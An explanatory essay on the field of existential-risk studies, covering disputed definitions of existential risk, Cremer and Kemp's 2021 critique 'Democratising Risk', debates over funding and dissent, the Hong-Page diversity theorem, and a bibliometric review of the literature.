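# Did a few philosophers and funders set the orthodoxy of existential-risk studies?

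## Existential-risk studies and the charges against it

Existential-risk studies is a small academic field that asks what could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and how to make that less likely. Its researchers work on nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Nuclear physicists were giving such warnings by the 1940s, and novelists well before them, but the field got its present name in 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) found that the field grew from around ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

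Critics argue that a handful of philosophers, most of them at Oxford, and a few very rich donors settled what this field is about, and that colleagues who disagreed had reason to keep quiet. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) is the best-known version of this case. It argues that the field's leading texts rest on an unusual moral outlook it calls techno-utopian, and that decisions about humanity's future need democratic scrutiny. Cremer and Kemp made the complaint about pressure on dissenters mostly outside the paper, in public comments when it was released.

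### What counts as an existential risk

The definition of existential risk is itself disputed, so its exact wording matters. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, began with a grid that sorts dangers by scope and intensity. The scope is personal, local (a region or group) or global (all of humankind). The intensity is "endurable" if the victims can recover or cope and "terminal" if they cannot. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

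Whether a disaster counts as endurable depends mostly on whether humanity could recover. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable because, though both would be horrible, humanity could eventually recover from them.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth too early or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of developing well in future. The paper divided these risks into four classes based on "technological maturity", a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Humanity might go extinct before reaching maturity, survive but never reach it, reach it in a badly and irreparably flawed way, or reach it and then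 lose everything. On this scheme, a civilisation that stays at roughly today's level of technology until the Earth becomes uninhabitable has suffered an existential catastrophe, even if its members live well.

*The Precipice* (Ord 2020), a book for general readers, defines existential risks much more briefly, as risks that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Besides extinction, the obvious case, Ord includes a worldwide collapse from which civilisation never recovers and an inescapable dystopia.

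To explain why lost potential should weigh so much, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between that war and extinction. Parfit thought the reverse, because extinction would also destroy all the history that might have followed. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, it has room for about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Bostrom bases his rule of thumb, "maxipok", on calculations like this. The rule is to maximise the probability of an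 outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

The sum assumes that the value of lives can be added up, and that a life has the same value whether the person already exists or may only come to exist in a distant century. Bostrom presents this as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and says the assumptions could be relaxed. Many philosophers reject them.

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher in the Oxford tradition, tries to clarify the definition of existential catastrophe in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Greaves treats Bostrom's 2013 wording and Ord's as essentially equivalent and asks what "potential" could mean. If it means the best future that remains possible, then nothing is lost under a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, but that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. That seems to be the wrong answer. Greaves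 prefers to measure the loss in expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability, but this requires a judgment about what makes a future valuable. A definition in terms of extinction alone avoids most of that difficulty but leaves out the permanent dictatorship, and Greaves finds no other existing definition that is purely descriptive.

Bostrom had already acknowledged in 2013 that what we regard as risky depends on a standard of evaluation. Whoever supplies that standard helps decide which dangers count as existential risks, so a dispute over the definition became a dispute over power.

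The definition of existential risk is not completely settled. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) found several definitions in use and no settled one. For the review, they chose a definition that covers human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide and does not mention "potential".

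### Neighbouring ideas

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide loss of life or well-being, whether or not humanity would recover. Existential risks are usually treated as the extreme end of this class. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008) brought the term to prominence, but its threshold has been unclear ever since. According to Sundaram and Mani, the book offered a threshold of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of economic loss. A later, widely used convention is the death of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. Covid-19 would meet the 2008 threshold on the higher estimates of its death toll, around 20 million, but falls far short of the later one.

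Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority; strong longtermism says it is often the overriding one. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its members have been the main source of the field's funding, though the movement did not begin with existential risk. Ord, who helped to found it, first worked on global poverty and set up Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities. By his own account, he came to existential risk reluctantly. The rationalist movement grew from online essays on clear reasoning and the dangers of AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and others. Its members overlap with effective altruists, but its founders' authority came from their writing and their following, not from university posts.

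### The main actors

The central body at Oxford was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute published Greaves's paper, and Ord and William MacAskill, another founder of effective altruism, also worked at the university. Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which the technology investor Jaan Tallinn co-founded. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker that mainly advises Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Most of the money it directed came from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Several of the critics belonged to the institutions they were criticising. When their paper appeared, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at CSER. Émile Torres, a philosopher who co-wrote a history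 of the field with CSER's SJ Beard, has warned that the field's founding outlook could be used to justify almost anything in the name of survival.

### Four claims in one accusation

The accusation, as people usually tell it, is that rich men paid a few philosophers, who told everyone else what to think. It combines four claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

1. Concentration: a few people and a few donors held most of the influence over the field.
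2. Agenda-setting: these people fixed the field's definitions and priorities.
3. Discouragement: people in the field, or those who paid for it, discouraged dissent.
4. Illegitimacy: nobody should have such influence over questions that concern everyone.

Concentration is the easiest charge to check, since that mostly means counting papers, citations, posts and grants. Cremer and Kemp point out that most of the field is based in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of its money comes from a few technology fortunes. Jehn and colleagues likewise find that a small subset of authors wrote many of the articles. But almost any new discipline begins with a few people and whoever is willing to fund them, so we would expect this concentration under an innocent explanation as well as under the critics' account.

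Agenda-setting is harder to show. A definition can spread because its author is powerful, because funders like it, or because other researchers find it useful, and citation counts look the same in all three cases. Evidence that rival definitions lost out for reasons other than merit, or that research topics shifted when funding did, would support the critics.

Insiders disagree about whether newcomers have been free to change the field. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, reprint Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* next to a history by Beard and Torres, which divides the field into three waves. In the 2000s a small group that included Bostrom and Yudkowsky framed the subject from the standpoint of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Effective altruists arrived around 2010 with money, recruits and an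 ethics that judges actions by their consequences. Since the late 2010s researchers with little interest in either outlook, and some who are hostile to both, have brought in methods from the study of complex systems. Both chapters give much the same account of the field's origins, but, as Beard and Hobson observe, the history presents a field that is maturing and diversifying, while Cremer and Kemp see forces at work to keep it close to its original ethics.

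The claim of illegitimacy is moral and political, and no data set will settle it. Cremer and Kemp take their definition of "elite" from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who uses the word for a group that random selection would be unlikely to produce and that holds decision-making power. Nearly every university department meets the first condition, so the argument is about the second. Scholars can reply that they only write papers, and Cremer and Kemp answer that these scholars also advise governments. A reader could accept everything the critics say about concentration and still think that donors may spend their money as they like and that expertise is always unevenly spread. A reader could also object to the influence even if nobody ever pressured a critic.

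### Three ways to discourage dissent

The word "discouraged" covers at least three different things, and the evidence for one is often useless for another.

Direct retaliation happens when a funder or employer withdraws money or work from someone because they criticised it. For example, a foundation might cancel a research centre's grant after one of the centre's staff attacks the foundation's philosophy in print. Retaliation usually leaves records, such as letters, budgets and contracts, but the motive is hard to prove because grants end for many reasons.

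Anticipatory self-censorship happens when people hold back, or hold others back, because they expect funders to be displeased. For example, a professor might advise a junior colleague to shelve a paper in case a donor reads it. The donor may never know about this, and might even have welcomed the paper. Such decisions rarely leave a written record, so the evidence has to come from interviews, surveys and people willing to describe what happened to them.

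Selection happens when a funder changes a field's opinions by choosing whom to support, without asking anyone to change their mind. Suppose a donor who believes AI is the gravest danger funds ten researchers who agree and one who studies volcanoes. After a decade, most of the field shares the donor's view, and everyone in it is sincere. Nobody has been threatened and probably nobody will complain, so testimony is a poor guide to whether selection has happened. Grant records over many years are more useful, as are formal models of how funding shapes what a research community believes.

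Arguments about the field often shift from one of these charges to another. A funder that can show it never punished a critic has answered the charge of retaliation, but not the charge of selection. Similarly, a frightened young researcher is good evidence of fear, but only weak evidence that anyone meant to cause it.

### Dates

- March 2002: Bostrom, then at Yale, publishes *Existential Risks*, which introduces the term.
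- 2005: The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford.
- July 2008: Oxford University Press brings out *Global Catastrophic Risks*.
- 2011: CSER begins at Cambridge, on Sundaram and Mani's dating.
- 2013: The journal *Global Policy* prints Bostrom's revised definition.
- 2020: Ord's *The Precipice* takes the subject to a general readership.
- December 2021: Cremer and Kemp release *Democratising Risk*.
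- April 2024: Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.

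## What the 2021 paper argues and how well it holds

Cremer and Kemp posted *Democratising Risk* online on 28 December 2021. They closely read the field's best-known texts to identify their moral assumptions and examine how those assumptions affect research and policy. Close reading can show that the field's definitions reflect a particular philosophy, but not why that philosophy spread, so it supports only part of the charge of agenda-setting. Many of the most detailed objections are in the comments under Cremer and Kemp's announcement of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

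### Three beliefs

The techno-utopian approach combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, so creating a happy person adds to the total just as helping an existing one does. Transhumanists expect our enhanced or digital successors to live much longer and richer lives than we do. Anyone who accepts all three beliefs will expect a technologically advanced future to contain nearly all the value there could ever be. On this view, failing to reach that future is a catastrophe, and the duty to prevent it might justify exceptional measures.

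Cremer and Kemp find the clearest statement of these beliefs in three of Bostrom's papers: the two that define existential risk, and *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which is about the value lost by delaying technological progress. They find the same outlook in almost every popular book on the subject, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice*, the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which had not yet come out. Other researchers had proposed different ways to classify catastrophes, but few people cited their work, and none of it offered a new definition of existential risk.

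Some readers replied that no such approach exists, since hardly anyone holds all three beliefs in full. The paper calls the approach an "ideal type", a simplified model that real cases match to varying degrees. It points out that we call many countries capitalist even though they differ a great deal. Using an ideal type is reasonable in intellectual history but risky when criticising people, because an objection to total utilitarianism does not apply to an author who rejects it. The paper accepts this in a footnote and limits each criticism to the works that rely on the belief in question.

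Ord's *The Precipice* is the hardest case for the paper because it gives reasons to care about existential risk that do not depend on utilitarianism, such as obligations between generations and the virtues of a civilisation. Cremer and Kemp answer that these reasons support preventing extinction but not strong longtermism. They seem to be right, but it follows that much of Ord's book does not depend on the three beliefs.

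One commenter on the Cremer and Kemp announcement made a similar point with the example of someone who wants eight billion unenhanced people to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and who gives future generations 1% of the weight of the present one. If people live for 80 years, about ten trillion will be born in that time. Even at 1%, they count for as much as 100 billion people today, more than twelve times the world's population. This person has a strong reason to prevent extinction, with no transhumanism and very little longtermism. So the field's concern with extinction does not depend on unusual values. The rest of Bostrom's definition might depend on them, since this person has no reason to mind if technology stops advancing.

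### A billion good years as a catastrophe

Suppose humanity settles into a peaceful, equal and sustainable way of life with roughly today's technology and keeps it up for a billion years. Bostrom's 2013 definition would count this as an existential catastrophe because humanity never reaches technological maturity, while a definition limited to extinction would count it as a success.

| Future | Existential catastrophe for Bostrom (2013)? | On an extinction-only definition? |
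|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war kills everyone this century | Yes | Yes |
| Civilisation collapses for good and a few foragers live on | Yes | No |
| Humanity reaches technological maturity under a permanent, terrible dictatorship | Yes | No |
| Humanity lives well and equally for a billion years with today's technology | Yes | No |

The last row makes more sense once we see what Bostrom is comparing it with. Cremer and Kemp cite his estimate that a civilisation spread across space could produce 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives, while a billion years on Earth would allow only 10¹⁶ lives. A billion good years on Earth would therefore achieve one part in 10⁴² of what was possible, which on that scale is hardly different from extinction next week.

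The paper says that the definition makes the two outcomes morally equivalent, and that many people would find this hard to accept. Outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad, but maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb, takes only the category into account. Suppose one policy carries a 10% chance of extinction, and another carries no chance of extinction but an 11% chance that humanity gets the billion good years and never reaches technological maturity. Both otherwise lead to maturity. Under maxipok, we should choose the first policy. Bostrom offers the rule only as a rough guide, but a strict count of expected lives gives the same answer, because 10¹⁶ lives are negligible beside 10⁵⁸.

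### What "potential" leaves open

Ord's definition does not mention technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp read *The Precipice* as saying that humanity's potential is the whole set of futures open to it, and that we can decide later which of them are best. Ord wants humanity to first reach "existential security", a state of very low risk, and then hold a "Long Reflection", a collective discussion of what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp object that this is circular, because we cannot tell which risks threaten our potential until we know what our potential is, and Ord wants us to leave that question until the risks are low.

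Ord's reasoning is circular, but less so than it appears. People who haven't decided what future they want can still know that extinction would prevent it, and the paper concedes that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction or a nuclear winter. The problem arises with outcomes that people survive. Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, and warns of a "desired dystopia" in which people choose to "completely renounce further technological progress". Both judgments depend on a view of what makes a future good, and Ord reaches them before the Long Reflection has begun.

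Cremer and Kemp add that people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality may not find a future without industry abhorrent. A commenter on their post replied that nearly half of all children would die young in such a world. This is a strong objection to giving up modern medicine, and many moral views would support it, but it does not apply to the billion good years, in which people would still have today's medicine.

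In one respect Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's open transhumanism, because readers can see it and reject it. A neutral word like "potential" may hide the same values, even from the author. The word also leaves undefined how much potential must be lost, how permanently, and how likely the loss must be, so two researchers could disagree about whether an event qualifies and have no way to settle it.

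Their remedy is to divide the subject into four parts:

- Extinction ethics asks how bad it would be for humanity to die out, and why.
- Existential ethics compares different forms of society, now and in the far future.
- The study of catastrophic risks looks for the causes of global catastrophes.
- The study of extinction risks asks what could turn such events, or anything else, into the end of humanity.

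This might help because journalists often report Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century as the chance of extinction, which is only one kind of existential catastrophe. The drawback, which Greaves identified, is that the scientific half of the field would no longer cover permanent dictatorship. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with a list of dystopias that would be unacceptable under most moral theories. That seems workable, although someone would still have to decide which theories to include.

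Cremer and Kemp changed little when their paper reappeared in Beard and Hobson's 2024 anthology. They added a box of highlights and moved the suggestion about dystopias from a footnote into the main text. They also reworded their description of existential ethics to say plainly that it covers how societies should be organised today. The figures for citations and funding still date from 2021.

### Lists of hazards and tiny probabilities

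Most books on existential risk list dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroids and AI. Cremer and Kemp think this confuses a hazard with a risk. When it assesses risk, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, also considers how exposed people are to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and what harm their responses might do. A fairly small volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it hit vital infrastructure. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might look safe on its own, but if a war stopped the spraying for long, the warming it had masked would return very quickly.

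The paper also argues that lists of risks favour dangers with a complete story. People can tell a story in which AI kills everyone, while climate change would act through many other weaknesses at once, so AI tops the list on thinner evidence. In *The Precipice*, Ord had admitted that the case for AI risk was the most speculative in the book. AI has advanced enormously since then, so this example holds up less well than the general point, which even critics of the paper accepted. One commenter who disagreed with much of the paper agreed that the line between "direct" and "indirect" risks was crude.

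The paper also criticizes the use of expected value. Bostrom's calculation for life on Earth gives a far more extreme result if people also settle space. Given a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will exist, lowering the risk of losing them by 10⁻²⁰ has an expected value of 10³² lives, vastly more people than have ever lived. When so many lives are at stake, almost any probability can justify almost any effort.

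Philosophers call the problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger who claims to be a wizard asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but the payoff is so large that the calculation still favours handing over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring any risk that falls below a threshold of plausibility.

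A commenter on the Cremer and Kemp announcement thought this unfair, because Bostrom and other defenders of the approach were among the first to write about these problems, and every alternative to expected value has problems too. For example, a single vote in most American states has less than a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, so ignoring probabilities below some threshold might imply that voting isn't worthwhile. Another commenter was willing to accept that conclusion.

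The voting example shows that small probabilities are only part of the problem. We can estimate the effect of a vote from past elections and polls, but nobody has a comparable record for the end of civilisation. Cremer and Kemp recognise that researchers who put the danger from AI at several per cent or more do not need tiny probabilities. A better objection still applies to these estimates: they are judgments, and writing them as numbers makes them look more scientific than they are.

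### Stopping dangerous technology

If new technology causes most of the danger, Cremer and Kemp ask, why does the field "rarely ask how to stop dangerous developments"? They suspect technological determinism, the belief that technology advances under its own momentum. Bostrom has conjectured that unless progress ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability. Other scholars argue that competing states will almost certainly build anything that gives them a large enough advantage. Cremer and Kemp observe in a footnote that researchers are much more willing to stop dangerous work in biology than in AI. Perhaps bans are easier in biology. They also suggest a less flattering reason, which is that the techno-utopian future requires advanced AI but not experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

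The paper's main counterexample is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of weather modification, and research on it seems to have declined afterwards.

Bostrom and Ord favour "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear why such fine control over technology worldwide would be easier than a ban.

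In a comment under Cremer and Kemp's announcement, Rubi called that remark "egregious". Rubi wrote that Cremer and Kemp had consulted more than twenty reviewers and still gave no case for the policy they were dismissing. Rubi also thought the paper covered too much and often asserted a problem with a citation or two instead of arguing for it. Cremer and Kemp replied that a useful critique had to be broad because the problems are connected, and that people should read the paper as something like a research agenda. They said they had not argued against differential development, only pointed out that little peer-reviewed work supports it.

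That reply explains the breadth but does not fully answer Rubi, because the case for differential development is easy to state. One capable country can defeat a ban by ignoring it, whereas a better vaccine is useful even if nobody else cooperates. Another commenter doubted that the United States, China and Russia would all give up a valuable technology without strong global governance, and the paper treats such governance as a danger in itself. The weather treaty shows that a narrower agreement can work, but nobody expected to get rich from weather weapons.

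The claim that the field rarely asks how to stop was a fair description of the leading books in 2021. *The Precipice*, for example, recommends research on making AI safe but does not call for a moratorium. One commenter on Cremer and Kemp's post reported seeing regular proposals within the community to stop or regulate AI, and another asked whether any of them were public. A year later, the AI researcher Katja Grace complained in her essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* that people worried about AI had hardly considered slowing it down.

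That changed quickly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark and Tallinn helped to found, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tallinn signed it. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, and a week later he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Campaigners founded PauseAI the same year to organise protests. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for an international ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The requirement for public support is close to what Cremer and Kemp had asked for.

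Cremer and Kemp's claim was about right in 2021 but out of date by 2023, though they left the sentence unchanged in the 2024 reprint. Their explanation holds up less well. Some of the loudest calls to stop came from people deeply influenced by transhumanism, especially Yudkowsky. Techno-utopian arithmetic even supports a long pause. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. The three beliefs rule out giving up advanced technology permanently, but most advocates of a pause are not asking for that.

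Cremer and Kemp presented bans as the simpler alternative to risky countermeasures, but enforcing a ban can also be risky. Yudkowsky, for example, wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

### Emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp use "response risk" to mean harm caused by efforts to prevent harm. Governments often take emergency powers in a crisis and keep them afterwards. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still underpinned American surveillance two decades later. The threat of nuclear war left the president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and justified unprecedented secrecy. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. If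 fear makes emergency powers easier to justify, fear of extinction should do so even more.

Their main example from within the field is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom imagines that some future invention might let a small group destroy civilisation, and asks what could prevent it. One answer is surveillance of everyone on Earth, perhaps with wearable "freedom tags" that carry cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp say the article "argues for the need for" such a system.

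Several commenters on Cremer and Kemp's announcement objected that this misrepresents Bostrom, who says only that surveillance might be necessary if the hypothesis is true, not that it is true, and who warns that such a system could entrench a despot. Cremer and Kemp replied that what matters is how people read the article. Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, then promoted the idea in a TED talk and a magazine essay. In the essay, he urged readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider fundamental changes.

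The commenters are right about what Bostrom wrote, and the paper should have included the condition. In the reply, the concern is instead that officials may adopt the idea and forget the condition. This could well happen, but the paper gives no example of a government using existential-risk research this way. Its evidence comes from terrorism, nuclear weapons and natural disasters, which people feared long before the field existed.

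### The case for democracy

Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to discuss which futures people prefer, and ordinary citizens to approve policies for reducing risk. They also want a more varied group of researchers. They give three reasons. Everyone has a stake in humanity's future, so excluding anyone from decisions about it requires a compelling argument. Diverse groups reason better than narrow ones. And voters act as a safeguard, because they are unlikely to accept a plan that sacrifices a billion living people for a slightly better chance of a galactic utopia.

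The claim about reasoning relies on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, usually summarised as "diversity trumps ability". Landemore (2013) built on it to argue that, other things being equal and under reasonable assumptions, including more people in a deliberation makes it smarter. Cremer and Kemp use both works to argue that democratic procedures have the best chance of finding the right path into the long-term future.

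The theorem says much less than its slogan. It is about searching for the highest point in a landscape. Each "problem solver" is a rule that takes a starting point and moves to a stopping point at least as high. The solvers work as a relay, each starting where the last one stopped. Hong and Page make four assumptions:

- Using the same solver twice in a row gets no further than using it once.
- Every solver sometimes stops short of the summit.
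- Wherever the search has stopped below the summit, at least one solver can move it on.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Abigail Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) uses a die to explain why a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best solvers. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and number one is the best. A team formed from fifty throws almost certainly includes all six, since the chance that a face is missing is less than one in a thousand. A team formed from the best fifty results of 10,000 throws is fifty copies of solver number one. The mixed team always finds the best solution, because when one member gets stuck, another can continue the search. The fifty copies do exactly as well as one copy, which sometimes fails.

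Thompson, a mathematician, concluded that the theorem is trivial. A team that includes the best solver and five others unsurprisingly beats a team of identical copies of the best solver. This doesn't help in choosing between real people, who are not copies of each other. The theorem was also false as published, because solvers can move back and forth forever between two points of the same height without climbing. Hong and Page also needed to assume that no two points have the same height.

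Hong and Page also ran a simulation, with 2,000 points and 6,840 solvers, in which ten random solvers beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result but thought that randomness explained it better than diversity. When she chose teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the typical random team. Thompson also pointed out that the measure counts how often two solvers' lists of numbers disagree, so we could equally call it hostility and conclude that hostility trumps ability.

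Other scholars have defended a more modest version. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied to Thompson in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation's result. Mayo-Wilson, another philosopher, reads the result as a counterexample to the idea that picking the best individuals, as a coach would for a relay race, always produces the best team. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the result changed when they varied how random the landscape was. That makes sense, since an expert has little to learn from a landscape with no pattern. They advised against reading the result too broadly.

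Critics have also challenged Landemore's step from the theorem to democracy. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) attributes some misguided attacks on the theorem to inaccurate informal summaries, but also shows that the theorem's assumptions cannot hold when there are only two options, as in many political votes. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends Thompson's critique to Landemore and constructs a similar theorem with the opposite conclusion, that ability trumps diversity.

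The theorem also fits Cremer and Kemp's case badly because it assumes that all problem-solvers agree completely about which solutions are better, whereas their central complaint is that people disagree about which futures are better. At most, the theorem could help with factual questions, such as how a pandemic might spread. Even there, it assumes that a group can recognise an improvement when it finds one, which is hard with events that have never happened.

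Their other two reasons do not depend on the theorem. People can have a right to a say in a decision even if their input does not improve it. The argument for a safety catch rests on historical evidence. They cite research finding that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to fight wars, and surveys in which the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that democracies do not prevent malnutrition.

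Rubi also raised the problem that future people cannot vote. Cremer and Kemp did not address this in their reply, but the paper contains part of an answer. Voters do not want to die in a global catastrophe, so by protecting themselves they also protect whoever comes after them. This reasoning holds for a nuclear war next year, but much less well for dangers that would arrive after today's voters are dead, or for precautions that are expensive now and useful only in a century. Still, leaving the decisions to philosophers does not give future people a vote either, and it gives the philosophers' guess about what future people would want more weight than everyone else's.

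### A harsher reading of the same ideas

Torres had worked with Kemp on an early draft, which Cremer first saw in December 2020. In the comments on Cremer and Kemp's post, Cremer wrote that they parted because Cremer wanted to start a debate within effective altruism, while Torres wanted to warn other people against the movement.

Torres made that case in *Against Longtermism*, an essay published in the magazine *Aeon* in October 2021. Torres warned that survival could become an excuse for almost anything, and argued that people who expect astronomical value in the future will come to see present suffering as trivial. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century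 eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who supported eugenics and popularised the word "transhumanism". They see the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual task, as a product of this tradition. They want developers to abandon that race and build limited systems for well-defined purposes. Cremer and Kemp, by contrast, want people to keep studying existential risk and to do it better.

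Defenders answer that an idea's origins do not tell us whether it is true. Many people who fear extinction have never accepted eugenics, and the label covers both people racing to build AI and people, like Yudkowsky, who want to ban it. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that concern for the future does not justify violating people's rights.

They also complain about selective quotation. Critics often cite a passage in the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis which suggests that saving a life in a rich country may, other things being equal, do more for the far future than saving one in a poor country. One commenter on the Cremer and Kemp announcement objected that this was a single paragraph from a 180-page thesis, and that Beckstead had pledged to give half of his income to charities fighting global poverty. Another thought the movement was trying to treat such texts as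 both speculative philosophy and guidance for donors and governments. This commenter argued that people should be very careful about acting on the texts if they are speculative, and that their authors have to take much more care over how others might use them if they are meant as guidance.

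## Who writes and who is cited

Cremer and Kemp built their case on a few famous texts, which may not be typical of the field. Counts of publications and citations cover more of it, and Jehn and colleagues produced the first systematic counts in 2025.

Their review is not independent of the dispute, because Kemp is one of its nine authors. Two of the others also work at CSER. The lead author, Florian Jehn, works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy paid for the research. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, the field's most prolific authors by the review's count, commented on drafts. These ties could bias the review in different directions, but the data and code are public, so anyone can check the results.

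### Mapping the literature

In July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found 3,437. To sort these by subject, they used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if their reference lists overlap. Three invented papers show how it works:

| Paper | Reference list |
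|---|---|
| A, on volcanoes and harvests | Bostrom's 2002 article; a crop model; a history of eruptions |
| B, on farming after a nuclear war | Bostrom's 2002 article; the same crop model; a study of food stores |
| C, on advanced AI | Bostrom's 2002 article; *Superintelligence*; a survey of AI researchers |

A and B share two references, while C shares only one with each. The method therefore places A and B closer together, although neither cites the other and they are about different disasters.

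The review also gave less weight to heavily cited references. Each shared reference adds 1/n to the strength of a link, where n is the number of documents in the collection that cite it. All three invented papers cite Bostrom, so his article adds 1/3 to each link. The crop model adds another 1/2 to the link between A and B, which brings its strength to 5/6, while each link to C stays at 1/3. If 500 papers cited Bostrom's article, sharing it would add 1/500.

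This is a sensible way to find topics, but the resulting map is a poor test of whether a few people set the agenda. Cremer and Kemp complain that nearly everyone relies on the same few definitions. A reference that nearly everyone shares has almost no effect on the clusters, so the field could divide into ten topics even if every paper took its definition from Bostrom.

Jehn and colleagues dropped about half of the documents because they had little or no overlap with the rest. They also removed very small clusters and those that most of the authors judged irrelevant, such as papers about the "existential risk" an illness poses to a patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. One, called Foundations, covers definitions, ethics and methods. Four deal with particular dangers or technologies: AI, pandemics, climate change and new biotechnologies. The other five are about food security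 after a catastrophe, governance, ways to manage risks, how people reason about them, and transhumanism.

One referee of Jehn and colleagues' paper thought the methods were solid but noted that tagging and interpreting the papers took a lot of subjective judgment, so another team would be unlikely to get exactly the same results.

*Democratising Risk* and another critique, a 2021 paper that objected to the field's openness to authoritarian solutions, were among the documents that fell outside the network. Their absence probably isn't evidence that the field ignores its critics. A document can drop out because its references are unusual or because OpenAlex has an incomplete record of them. An incomplete record is the likelier explanation for *Democratising Risk*, in which Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom, Ord and much of the rest of the field. Jehn and colleagues read through the unconnected documents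 by hand and discussed both critiques in the review.

### Who writes the papers

A small group of authors wrote most of the documents in two of the clusters, Foundations and food security. Authorship in the other clusters is spread much more widely. This supports the charge of concentration, but critics don't usually name the most prolific authors. These include Baum, who co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, and Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED. Many of the others also work on food security.

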